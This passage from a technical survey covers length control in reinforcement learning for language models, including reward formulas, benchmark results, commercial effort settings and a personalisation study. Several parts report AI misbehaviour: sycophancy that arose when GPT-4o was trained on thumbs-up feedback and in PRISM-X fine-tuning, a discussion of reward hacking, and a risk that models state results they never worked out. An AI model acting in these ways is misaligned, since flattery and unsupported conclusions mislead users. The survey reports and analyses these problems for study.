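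This reward model compares two answers at a time, but GRPO needs a score for each of the 16 responses in a group. Comparing every pair, as Yang and colleagues later did for Nemotron-Cascade 2, would take 120 comparisons per prompt. The developers instead arranged the responses in a circle and compared each with the next, which took 16 comparisons. They ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. A response's base reward is the average of its scores against its two neighbours.

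When both answers in a match receive the same helpfulness score, the ranking breaks the tie:

first score = first score + (3.5 − ranking), second score = second score + (ranking − 3.5).

Two answers that both score 4, with a ranking of 3, get rewards of 4.5 and 3.5. As a side effect, a response's reward depends partly on the answers it is compared with. An answer that scores 4 gets a reward of 3.5 when compared with a slightly better answer that also scored 4, but keeps its 4 when compared with one that scored 3.

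For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA later trained a reward model that follows written principles, which let the developers guide Super's behaviour on subjects such as safety and its own identity (*Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026). They used this reward model throughout reinforcement learning, whereas they had used Nano's only in a final stage.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) drops comparisons within the group altogether. It compares each of the 16 responses with the same fixed answer from Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, and averages the scores on separate criteria instead of asking for an overall score. Once the model has become much better than the fixed answer, most of its responses may win easily, and the comparison may no longer separate them.

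### Separate length terms for the trace and the answer

When Nano's developers trained on the base reward alone, responses quickly grew longer. Most of the growth was in the reasoning trace, but the reward model judged only the final answer. The developers therefore distinguish this growth from reward hacking. A longer trace could not raise the score directly, so the model was probably reasoning for longer because that produced slightly better answers. DeepSeek-R1 had done the same in mathematics, but most requests in preference data need little reasoning, and Nano's developers considered much of the extra text redundant.

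Their remedy, Group Relative Length Control, measures the trace and the answer separately. Each part gets a weight according to its place in the group:

weight = 1 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest).

The shortest trace has a weight of 1 and the longest a weight of 0. Subtracting the group's average weight makes the weights sum to zero, so they leave the group's average reward unchanged. The developers do the same for the answers and then calculate

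reward = base reward + 0.5 × centred trace weight + 0.5 × centred answer weight.

Another rule rewards brevity in good responses. The response with the shortest trace gains 0.5 if its base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile. The response with the shortest answer gains 0.5 on the same condition, and one response can receive both bonuses.

The table applies these rules to an invented group of four responses. The last two rows show how far each response is above or below the group's average. Training makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

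| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Trace tokens | 2,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Answer tokens | 300 | 500 | 500 | 700 |
| Trace term | +0.125 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Answer term | +0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Bonus | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total reward | 5.375 | 4.25 | 3.75 | 2.625 |
| Base reward relative to average | +0.625 | +0.125 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
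| Total reward relative to average | +1.375 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −1.375 |

A has the shortest answer and the best score, so it gets a bonus. B has the shortest trace, but its score is below the top band. B and C have answers of the same quality and length, and the base reward alone would make both more likely. The length terms give them different rewards, and training makes C less likely because of its 5,000-token trace.

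These terms are substantial relative to the helpfulness score, which runs only from 1 to 5. A response with the shortest trace and the shortest answer gains a full point over one with the longest of both, and it can earn another point in bonuses. Like Kimi k1.5's penalty, the terms do not depend on how wide the range of lengths is.

The developers report that verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy. That figure covers the reasoning trace and the answer together, so it doesn't show how much less users had to read.

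### Alternating tight and loose penalties

Nemotron 3.5 Bolt is a small model for voice assistants and game characters. In November 2026 its developers used the same kind of separate length terms on prompts that the generative reward model scored. They tightened and loosened these terms and one other control in a cycle during training.

The other control was whether training excluded responses that exceeded the token limit on the remaining tasks. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB*, that limit was 4,096 tokens with a trace and 1,024 without. When training included these responses, they presumably counted as failures, which discouraged the model from writing them. A loose phase may let the model find better answers by writing more, and a tight phase may then shorten them. The developers give no results for a run with constant penalties of the same average strength, so the cycle itself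 may not have caused the improvement.

Bolt's developers also dropped fine-tuning on demonstrations. In early tests, demonstrations from a mixture of other models had made Bolt better at using software tools, but worse at conversation and wordier.

Bolt's developers, unusually, measured the length of the final answer alone. In their test, answers no longer than a human-written one get high marks for concision. A model judge scores quality separately, and the final score is the average of the two. Bolt scored 82.5, compared with 80.0 for the Gemma model it started from. With the trace switched off, the scores were 78.7 and 75.4. The prompts ask for brief answers, so the test measures how well the model follows that request, not whether it is concise when a user says nothing about length.

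For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA applied a small length penalty to the reasoning trace only. It also penalised the reward model for long reasoning, which made judging faster.

### Multiplying the reward by a length factor

Nano's method adds its length terms to the quality score, so a response can earn them without being any good. Li and colleagues consider this the main flaw of added penalties. In March 2026 they proposed Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), which multiplies instead:

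reward = quality × 1 / (1 + α × length / mean length).

The mean is the group's average response length, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With an α of 0.33, a response of average length keeps 75% of its quality score, a response half that length keeps 86%, and a response twice that length keeps 60%.

Suppose that on a hard prompt the model's usual answers score 0.30, while a one-line answer with almost no tokens scores 0.10. Subtracting a penalty of 0.25 for average length would leave the usual answer with 0.05, less than the one-line answer, so the model would learn to write one-line answers on such prompts. GR3 instead multiplies the score by a length factor, which leaves the usual answer with about 0.23, still more than the one-line answer. Shortening a bad answer raises its reward very little under GR3 because the score being multiplied is low.

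If quality can only be 0 or 1, multiplying it by a length penalty has the same effect as penalising only correct responses. GR3 extends that rule to graded scores without a threshold. Li and colleagues also tried penalising length only when an answer's quality score exceeded a threshold. Every threshold they tried produced lower rewards than ordinary GRPO, and responses became shorter than those of the model before training.

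Multiplying the quality score by a factor that shrinks with length works only if the score is never negative. A response with a raw score of −4 would get −3 at average length but −2.4 at twice that length, so the model would be rewarded for making it longer. Li and colleagues therefore subtracted a reference answer's raw score from each answer's raw score and used the sigmoid function to convert the difference to a number between 0 and 1.

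GRPO's division by the standard deviation also weakens the protection against rewarding poor answers for being short. If every answer in a group has a quality of 0.10, that factor cancels, and length differences affect the advantages as much as they would in a group of excellent answers. The protection works only when the group includes better answers that score higher than the short, poor ones.

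### How GR3 chooses its strength

Li and colleagues set α with a short trial at the start of training. They imagine a response with the best quality in its group and average length, and require that its reward be no lower than the group's average:

best quality / (1 + α) ≥ average reward after rescaling.

They then choose the largest α that meets this condition in at least 99.9% of groups. They do not try to protect every excellent response, which is impossible when nearly every response in a group is excellent.

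GR3 measures length against the group's mean, while Arora and Zanette's penalty measures it in standard deviations. When a model solves an easy problem in nearly the same way each time, its responses may differ by only a few tokens, which a penalty based on standard deviations treats as a large gap. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 800 steps with each method. On MATH-500, accuracy was 60.5% with the stronger of two versions of Arora and Zanette's penalty and 88.7% with GR3. On the harder AIME 2024, the accuracies were much closer, at 41.3% and 44.0%.

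The table shows GR3's results on both kinds of task, with average tokens in brackets. The chat model, Qwen3-8B, answered without a reasoning trace. The mathematics and programming results come from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |
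| AIME 2025 | 39.4 (14,032) | 44.7 (12,540) | 46.9 (8,582) |
| MATH-500 | 92.1 (3,994) | 92.1 (5,006) | 94.0 (1,764) |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.7 (11,496) | 42.4 (10,956) | 41.6 (7,504) |

The chat results are clearer evidence about what people read, because every token was part of the answer. Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of the answers, while GR3 left it almost unchanged and scored slightly higher. The researchers did not adjust the ArenaHard scores for length, so a judge that favours long answers would have helped ordinary GRPO, which still scored lower. A 4-billion-parameter model gave similar results, except that ordinary GRPO lowered its length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 33.9, while GR3 raised it to 44.1.

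Li and colleagues suggest that GR3 can beat ordinary training because the model learns more about the steps that mattered when the reward is spread over fewer tokens. They did not test this explanation separately.

They used a much weaker length factor for chat (α = 0.00133) than for mathematics and programming (α = 0.33). At the chat setting, doubling a response's length lowers its reward by about 0.1%. The sigmoid may explain how such a weak factor held length steady. An answer that beats the reference by 8 points gets 0.9997 and one that beats it by 10 gets 0.99995, so once most answers are far ahead of the reference, even a 0.1% reduction for length outweighs the difference in their quality rewards. That would also fit the training run, in which answers first grew and then shrank as scores levelled off.

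### When one response's bonus counts against another

In September 2026 Weng and colleagues criticised both Nano's method and GR3 for changing the rewards before the algorithm calculates the advantages. Since a response's advantage is measured relative to its group, changing some rewards also changes the advantages of all the other responses in the group.

The four drafts have rewards of 0.60, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74, which average 0.69. The second draft is 0.01 above that average, so training makes it slightly more likely. If the last two drafts each receive a brevity bonus of 0.10, the average rises to 0.74. The second draft is then 0.04 below average, so training makes it less likely, even though neither the draft nor its reward has changed.

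This happens whenever a response's lead over the average is smaller than the average bonus. Here the lead is 0.01 and the average bonus is 0.05. With rewards of 0 and 1, the lead is usually larger. If the first draft were wrong and the other three correct, each correct draft would lead by 0.25, and the same bonuses could not push any of them below the average.

To measure how often GR3 reverses the sign of an advantage, Weng and colleagues applied it to responses they had stored during training. They used the original graded scores and then four binary versions of them, such as 1 for the top half of a group and 0 for the rest. With α set to 0.3, GR3 reversed the following shares of advantages.

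| Source of the quality score | Graded scores | Binary scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 5.08% | 0.10% |
| Model judge with a rubric | 18.56% | 0.15% |
| Model judge without a rubric | 11.54% | 0.66% |
| Average | 11.73% | 0.30% |

Reversals were nearly 40 times as common with graded scores. Both columns use the same responses, so the difference comes from the form of the reward. The binary figures do not show what would happen in real training on checkable problems, where the responses would be different.

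The researchers then tested whether the reversals do any harm. They trained Qwen3-4B with GR3 and intervened only when it had reversed a sign. Their main measure is quality-gain retention, the share of the improvement from training on quality alone that survives length control:

retention = (score with length control − starting score) / (score from quality-only training − starting score).

Ordinary GR3 kept 75.5% of the gain. Replacing each reversed advantage with zero raised this to 86.8%, flipping the sign back raised it to 83.6%, and restoring the original advantage raised it to 80.0%. All four models shortened responses by 31–33%. Average scores varied by about half a point between repeated runs of the main methods, which corresponds to four or five percentage points of retention. The smallest improvement could therefore be due to chance.

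### QGLAS: adding the bonus after the advantage

Weng and colleagues call their own method Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS). It calculates the advantages from quality alone and then adds a bonus to some of them:

new advantage = quality advantage + λ × h.

Only responses that already have a positive advantage can get a bonus, and only if they are shorter than the average of that favoured set. For those responses,

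h = (average length of favoured responses − length) / (0.5 × average length of favoured responses), up to a maximum of 1.

A response 10% shorter than the average has an h of 0.2, and one at least 50% shorter has an h of 1. Every other response has an h of 0 and keeps its original advantage. The bonus only increases advantages that are already positive, so it can't change their sign.

The scale λ is different for each group. It depends on the overall spread, which is the best reward minus the 25th percentile, and on the favoured spread, which is the gap between the best and worst favoured responses:

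λ = overall spread × [0.3 + 0.3 × (1 − favoured spread / overall spread)].

The bracket approaches 0.6 when the favoured responses are nearly equal in quality, which gives brevity more weight, and falls towards 0.3 when they are far apart. This version suits the researchers' experiments, which left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When that division is included, λ is also divided by the standard deviation.

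In the example, the last three drafts are the favoured ones. The 25th percentile is 0.675, the overall spread is 0.065 and the favoured spread is 0.04, so λ is 0.027. The table adds token counts and compares the two ways of rewarding brevity. Advantages are differences from the group's average.

| Reward | Tokens | Quality alone | With 0.10 added to the last two rewards | With QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
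| 0.60 | 1,200 | −0.090 | −0.140 | −0.090 |
| 0.70 | 3,200 | +0.010 | −0.040 | +0.010 |
| 0.72 | 1,000 | +0.030 | +0.080 | +0.057 |
| 0.74 | 1,800 | +0.050 | +0.100 | +0.055 |

The first draft is short but poor, and it receives no bonus for brevity. The second is long and good, and QGLAS does not change its advantage. Of the last two, the 1,000-token draft now has a slightly higher advantage than the 1,800-token draft, which scored 0.02 higher. This can happen because QGLAS preserves the sign of each advantage but not their order.

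In training with the reward model, such changes of order affected 3.5% of pairs of favoured responses. The rate was 12.3% in the fifth of pairs closest in quality and zero in the fifth furthest apart, so brevity mostly changed the order of responses that were similar in quality.

A developer can also limit the length penalty to poorer responses. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a training run that penalises length only in responses whose reward is at or below their group's average. The penalty begins above 32,768 tokens and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 49,152 tokens. This discourages the model from wasting computation on long failures.

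However, that penalty is applied to the reward before advantages are computed, so it can cause the opposite reversal, turning a response's negative advantage positive. If four responses score 0.50, 0.68, 0.80 and 0.82, the second is 0.02 below the average. If the first then loses 0.25 for excessive length, the average falls to about 0.64, and training encourages the second because it is now above average. Penalising only weak responses also does not reward the model for shortening good ones. Late in the run, the developers added a small length term covering the group.

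### Results at about 30% compression

Weng and colleagues trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash, on 13,000 open-ended prompts that covered writing, instructions and decisions. They adjusted each method's strength until responses were about 30% shorter than those from quality-only training. The table shows the scores for Qwen3-4B. GPT-4.1 judged the answers for hard prompts and creative writing, which are two parts of Arena-Hard-v2, a newer version of ArenaHard. A program scored the IFBench answers.

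| Qwen3-4B | IFBench | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Average | Average tokens | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.2 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 20.5 | 3,792 | |
| Quality only | 26.9 | 21.0 | 48.2 | 32.0 | 4,207 | 100% |
| GR3 | 25.1 | 17.1 | 45.5 | 29.2 | 2,824 | 75.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano's method | 24.8 | 20.1 | 42.5 | 29.1 | 2,877 | 74.9% |
| QGLAS | 26.0 | 20.4 | 50.5 | 32.3 | 2,845 | 102.0% |

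On GLM-4.7-Flash, QGLAS kept 98.4% of the gain, GR3 70.2% and Nano's method 68.3%. Across the two models, QGLAS kept 98.4–102.0% and the older methods 68.3–75.5%. When GPT-4.1 compared the Qwen3-4B answers directly, it preferred QGLAS's answers to those from both older methods in all three runs, on hard prompts and on creative writing.

The 30% compression used in the comparison is close to the most that QGLAS can achieve without losing any of the gain. At 35% compression it kept 91% of the gain, and at 46% it kept 74%. The older methods also did much better at gentler settings. Both kept about 94% of the gain when responses were 16–17% shorter, so a developer who wants only a modest reduction would benefit less from switching to QGLAS.

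Weng and colleagues also removed parts of QGLAS one at a time. Using the same λ for every group reversed no signs but reduced the share of the gain kept from 102.0% to 82.0%. Moving the bonus back into the reward reversed only about 1% of signs in the stored responses, but reduced the share kept to 87.9%. Avoiding sign reversals, the principle behind the method, therefore explains only part of its advantage. Adjusting the strength of the bonus to each group seems to matter at least as much.

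### How far to trust the comparison

The retention figures for Qwen3-4B depend mostly on creative writing, which accounts for about 90% of the total gain from quality-only training. On hard prompts alone, QGLAS kept 88% of the gain, Nano's method 83% and GR3 27%. The scores of the first two differ by 0.3 points, which is less than the variation between repeated runs.

Quality-only training made both models worse at following instructions, before any length control was added. Qwen3-4B lost 2.3 points on IFBench, far less than GLM-4.7-Flash. QGLAS lowered each model's score by about one more point. Retention is measured against quality-only training, so a method can keep 98% of the gain while leaving a model much worse at following precise instructions than it was before training.

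The reward model probably caused the fall. When Weng and colleagues replaced it with a model judge, quality-only training raised Qwen3-4B's IFBench score from 29.2 to about 33, whether or not the judge used a rubric. In both cases, QGLAS shortened responses by 28–29% and kept 99.4% of the gain. The researchers acknowledge that QGLAS assumes the quality signal is reliable, and that length control cannot fix a poor one.

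GPT-4.1 was the only judge in the main experiments, and no people rated the answers. The researchers had a large Qwen3.5 model judge the same outputs again, and it ranked the four training methods in the same order. When they applied Arena-Hard's own adjustment for length, QGLAS still beat GR3 and Nano's method, but its margin of error overlapped with that of quality-only training, so the 102.0% is not evidence that shortening improved the answers. The researchers tested only two models. They trained Qwen3-4B three times for the main comparison, but GLM-4.7-Flash only once per method because of the cost.

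GR3 may also have been at a disadvantage. The lowest α in the tests was 0.1, about 75 times the 0.00133 that Li and colleagues had used for chat. The two settings are hard to compare, because Weng and colleagues rescaled the rewards differently and did not divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, an α of 0.00133 would probably have had almost no effect. Every value they tested also met GR3's own condition in at least 99.9% of groups, including an α of 0.6, at which the model kept only 45% of the gain. With graded scores, that condition protects little more than the best response in each group, which usually has a comfortable lead over the others.

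The token counts include both the reasoning trace and the answer. Nano's method controls the two lengths separately, but GR3 and QGLAS use only the total, so a reasoning model could reach 30% compression by shortening only its traces.

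## Letting each user choose length and style, 2025–2026

The training methods described so far give a model one default length and style, which may suit only a narrow majority of users. Suppose 60% of raters prefer paragraphs to a list for some kind of question. The Bradley-Terry model fits that split by scoring paragraphs 0.405 points higher. If the starting model used both layouts equally often, RLHF with a penalty weight (β) of 0.1 on drift from that model would make paragraphs exp(0.405 / 0.1), or about 57, times as likely as lists. The trained model would write paragraphs 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer lists would rarely get one.

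The same person may also want a two-sentence answer when reading on a phone and a two-page answer when working at a desk. Users can state such preferences in the prompt, but the model has to be trained to follow them.

### Rewards for meeting a stated limit

A program can check whether an answer stays within 100 words, has three paragraphs or avoids bullet points, so developers can train models to follow such instructions with RLVR. Nemotron-Cascade's instruction stage did this, giving a reward of 0 to any answer that broke the instruction. For a reasoning model, the checker has to remove the trace before counting words, because the user's limit applies only to the answer.

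An all-or-nothing check gives a 105-word answer and a 400-word answer the same 0 when the limit is 100. If every response in a GRPO group fails, the model learns nothing. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, used a graded reward instead:

reward = 1 − |words − target| / target, down to a minimum of 0.

A 90-word answer to a request for 100 words scores 0.9, and a 170-word answer scores 0.3. The formula is almost the same as in Singhal and colleagues' length-only experiment, except that the target comes from the user's prompt.

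Graded rewards have a weakness too, because they can strongly reinforce a poor response that is merely better than the others in its group. If three responses get 0.1 and the fourth gets 0.3, the fourth has an advantage of +1.73, although it missed the target by 70%. *LARFT* therefore adds a second task, in which the model reads its own earlier output and states how many words it contains. Even a response that badly missed its target is a valid example for this task, because a program can supply the correct count. The counting task has the most weight early in training, and its weight falls to zero by the end.

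*LARFT* trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 8,732 prompts, with targets from 10 to 4,000 words. Scores on three tests of length-following rose by an average of 20.9 points, while scores on four tests of general ability fell by 1.5. The strongest reinforcement learning baseline came within 4.6 points of *LARFT*, so most of the improvement seems possible without the counting task. Judged quality rose by 2.2 points, although the length reward contains no term for quality.

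LIFEBench, one of the three tests, has 10,800 cases in English and Chinese, with targets from 16 to 8,192 words or characters, according to *Length Value Model*. Each case asks for exactly, at most or at least the target length. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described precise length control as a persistent challenge, especially for long texts, where models either stop well short or run over, though their own models date from 2024. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following instructions than its predecessors, but its guide gives no figures for length.

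### Training traces towards a requested number of tokens

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, applied the same idea to reasoning. They added "Think for N tokens" to each mathematics problem, with N drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepScaleR with GRPO on

reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |N − length|,

where correctness is 1 or 0. If N is 1,000, a correct response of 3,000 tokens gets 0.4 and a wrong response of exactly 1,000 tokens gets 0. A correct response would have to miss by more than 3,333 tokens to score below a wrong one that hit the target.

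As with other length penalties, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's weight when every response in a group is correct. Here, the weight also cancels when every response is wrong, because wrong responses lose reward for missing the target length too.

This version, L1-Exact, has to use up its allowance even on easy problems. A correct 400-token response to a request for 1,000 tokens loses 0.18. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained it further to treat N as a maximum:

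reward = correctness × [0.5 + α × (N − length)], with the bracket limited to between 0 and 1.

If α is again 0.0003, a correct response gets 0.5 at the limit, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens below and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens above. A correct response slightly over the limit still earns more than a wrong one.

The main comparison was with s1, which needs no training for length control. It cuts off the reasoning trace when the budget runs out, or inserts the word "Wait" to prolong it. With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1's accuracy was 20 to 25 percentage points higher. L1 can fit its solution to the budget, whereas s1 often cuts one off midway. L1-Exact scored about 1% below a model trained with the same 4,000-token limit but no length control, and L1-Max, which treats the budget as a maximum, matched that model. On four mathematics benchmarks, L1-Max averaged 47.8% with about 820 tokens per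 response, compared with 45.6% for GPT-4o at a similar length. GPT-4o is far larger, but it is a general chat model, whereas L1 was trained on 40,000 mathematics problems.

L1's average length on mathematics was within about 3% of the target, but this average hides larger errors in individual responses, because those that are too long cancel out those that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18%, and longer training reduced it to 10%. Control was weaker on subjects outside the training data, with average length off by 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge. The largest errors were at high budgets, where the questions gave the model little to reason about.

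Although the prompt presents N as the number of tokens for thinking, N covers the whole response, including the answer. At small budgets L1 often gave only the result, so a user who asked it to think less also got less explanation. At the largest budgets, most of the additional tokens went to the reasoning trace.

The South Korean company Naver used both rewards to train a larger reasoning model. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), Naver trained the model for about 300 steps on the exact version and 100 on the maximum version. It used only five budgets, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, so that the model would learn them faster.

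### Switches and budgets from demonstrations

Developers can also teach this kind of control with fine-tuning. NVIDIA did this for Nemotron 3 Nano before the preference training, which controlled length through the reward. It removed the reasoning trace from a random 10% of the training samples, so the model learned to answer directly when a user switches reasoning off. In another 3%, it cut the trace short but kept the original answer.

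A sample with a 9,000-token trace might be cut so that the same answer follows 2,000 tokens of unfinished work. The model learns to answer wherever the trace stops, so software can enforce a budget by ending the trace at the limit. Unlike L1's reward, this training does not teach the model to plan for the budget. It may also teach the model to state results it has not worked out, because the original answer relied on reasoning that the cut removed.

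### Settings in current commercial models

Commercial developers mostly offer a few named levels rather than a number of tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has six levels of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max", and three levels of verbosity, which controls how detailed the answer is. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* introduced verbosity as a way to make replies more or less expansive without rewriting the prompt. It suggests the high level for teaching and audits.

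OpenAI recommends using the verbosity setting to control default length and adding instructions for particular tasks. *Using GPT-5.6* advises developers who want a short answer to list what it must keep, such as the conclusion, the supporting evidence, any important caveat and the next step. It also warns that "Be concise" can now make some answers too brief, because GPT-5.6 is already more concise than GPT-5.5.

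Anthropic's effort setting has five levels on its newest models. It is meant to scale both the reasoning trace and the answer, but its effect on the answer can be small. Anthropic's *Effort* says that on Claude Fable 5.2 the setting "barely changes how long the model's replies are", and advises developers to control reply length through the prompt. The same applies to Claude Opus 5. Lowering effort on these models may therefore save money and time without shortening replies.

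Google's equivalent is the thinking level, which controls how deeply the model reasons before it answers. Google says Gemini 3.8 Flash offers low, medium and high, with medium as the default. These levels don't guarantee a token count. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* calls them relative guidelines, and Anthropic describes effort as a behavioural signal, not a strict budget. At low effort, Claude still reasons about hard enough problems, but less than it would at a higher level. A developer who needs a strict limit still has to cap output tokens.

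### PRISM-X: learning preferences from each person's ratings

Settings require users to know what they want and to say so. A model could instead learn each person's preferences from past ratings. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct test of this with real people. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries described how they wanted AI models to behave and rated models' answers. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to try models trained on those ratings.

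Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The original model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does not write a reasoning trace.
- A version trained with DPO on everyone's ratings together.
- A personalised version, trained on the same ratings but told who gave each one.
- A Llama model with information about the participant in its prompt. This was either basic demographic details or those details plus a profile written by GPT-4o from the participant's earlier statements and conversations.

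The personalised version places ten learned, token-sized vectors before each prompt. Each person's vectors are a different mixture of a shared set of components, so what the model learns from one person can help with others who have similar tastes. Training combines two DPO losses, one with the person's own vectors and one with a generic set that is also used for new users.

Participants held four conversations with each model. One was on a subject they chose, and the others were about their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote an opening prompt, picked the best of the four replies, talked to all four models for at least two minutes, then ranked and rated the models. The ratings and payments in the table are differences from the original model.

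| | First reply chosen | Rating out of 100 | Weekly price people would pay | First reply, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.0% | – | – | 306 |
| Personal information in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 | 262 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 | 355 |
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 | 355 |

Most of the benefit came from training on other people's ratings. Personalisation added only 1.5 points to the average rating, and its lead over general training was not statistically significant in the final rankings. The diversity of the data may partly explain the small gap. If people return to the same subjects in the same style, a model trained on everyone's ratings can infer some of their preferences from the prompt alone.

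Length explains much of the remaining difference in how often participants chose each model's replies. First replies from the two fine-tuned models averaged 71 characters (about a dozen words) longer than those from the other two models, and 49 characters longer than those from the original model alone. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a participant choosing that reply. At that rate, 49 characters would multiply the odds by about 1.25. The actual factors were 1.31 for general training and 1.46 for personalised training. The prompted model's replies were 44 characters shorter than the original's, which would predict a factor of 0.82, and the actual factor was 0.80.

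The researchers' own adjustment for length supports the same conclusion. It sharply reduced the advantage of general training, and the prompted model's disadvantage was no longer significant in choices and rankings. The personalised model kept a smaller but significant lead on every measure. As with the leaderboards, this adjustment may remove some credit for useful content. Training lengthened the replies even though the models in the 2023 study had been told to stay under 50 words so that length would not distort the ratings.

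Fine-tuning also made the models more specific, more sycophantic (agreeing too readily or flattering the user) and more inclined to act like a friend, according to GPT-5.4's grades of their replies. At equal length, people gave higher ratings to replies that showed more of any of these traits. Specificity had the largest effect, at 4.9 rating points for each point on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues warn that people may reward sycophancy in a short conversation but be worse off for it over months of use.

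They also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, since developers often test personalisation on simulated users. The simulations reproduced the overall ranking of the four models almost exactly but predicted individual favourites poorly. When GPT-4o read a participant's real conversations, it picked that person's favourite model 40% of the time. When it held its own conversations, it did so 32% of the time, little better than the 25% expected by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

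The simulated users favoured longer replies about as much as people did, but they had a much stronger bias towards whichever model came first. In its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last model best 7% of the time, while people did so 24% and 29% of the time. Simulations may therefore be good enough to choose a default for everyone, but they were bad at predicting individuals, which personalisation requires.

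### Feedback from people using the product

Companies with popular chatbots have a much larger source of ratings. ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which takes less effort than the pairwise votes in most preference datasets. But each of these ratings applies to a single answer rather than comparing two, and only some users give them.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. In an account published that May, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Routine evaluations had looked good, and people in a small trial had seemed to like the new model. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers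 had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The later results from *PRISM-X* fit this account, since people in that study also rated more sycophantic replies higher.

A year later, on 5 May 2026, OpenAI announced a new default model for ChatGPT in *GPT‑5.5 Instant*, promising tighter answers with less "verbosity and overformatting" and fewer gratuitous emojis. The announcement includes a figure of 30.2% fewer words, but this describes only one sample answer. In the Malay version, the figure appears in a caption under two replies to a user who wants a talkative co-worker to be quiet. OpenAI prefers the newer, shorter reply there but concedes that the older one was more complete. The announcement does not give an average length or explain how OpenAI trained the change.

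Four weeks later OpenAI replaced the model with a revised version, and one of its research leads called the earlier one "too bullet pilled". According to release notes quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, the revised model would give fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses". A company can misjudge its default style even when it has hundreds of millions of users, and each correction changes the style for all of them at once.

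### Stated settings or inferred profiles

People in *PRISM-X* were more comfortable with methods that ask for their preferences than with methods that infer them. On average, they rated the acceptability of the first group 74.2 out of 100 and the second 52.5. They liked stating preferences and rating answers best, and liked inferences from psychological traits or physical responses least. Chat history came in between, because people thought it useful but felt it gave them less control.

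A stated setting is easy to inspect and change, and a developer can test whether the model obeys it. But writing one takes work, because users have to notice what they dislike, put it into words, and revise those words when the model changes. Even then, the instruction may be vague. OpenAI advises developers to replace labels like "friendly" with specific choices, such as when to offer reassurance.

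Inferring preferences saves that effort but can go wrong without the user noticing. Someone who asked for brief answers while travelling may not want a brief answer about a medical result. Demographic details are an especially weak guide. In *PRISM-X*, models prompted with them averaged 52 out of 100, compared with 59 for models that also had a summary of the person's preferences and roughly the same for the original model with no personal information.

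The user may also be unable to see what the model has inferred, because nobody can read a preference for short paragraphs in ten learned vectors. ChatGPT is more open because it can show which saved memories or past chats it used and lets the user delete or correct them, but OpenAI acknowledges that this list may not include every factor that shaped an answer.

For length and formatting, stated preferences seem a better starting point than inferred ones. Most people can describe the length or layout they want in a few words, and a program can often check the result. Inferring preferences is more useful for qualities that are hard to describe, although the 1.5-point gain in *PRISM-X* suggests that it may not add much. Participants in that experiment had no length setting, so it can't show whether one would have pleased them more than the personalised model did. Its prompted models received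 some participants' own descriptions of what they wanted and improved little, but these models were small and not specially trained to follow such requests.

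## How length and density affect readers, 2025–2026

A preference vote records which answer someone liked, but not whether they understood it, noticed a mistake in it or made a better decision because of it. Clinicians in the study by Elhassan and colleagues tended to prefer longer answers, although longer answers also received negative accuracy ratings more often. To find out what helps readers, researchers have to give people a task that uses an answer and measure how well they do it.

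### Longer explanations make people more confident

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that language models' answers were correct. Each person saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, while a version of GPT-4o answered trivia. Most participants knew little about the exam subjects, so they had to rely largely on the explanations.

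For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had a median of 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words, enough to state the answer and the model's confidence.

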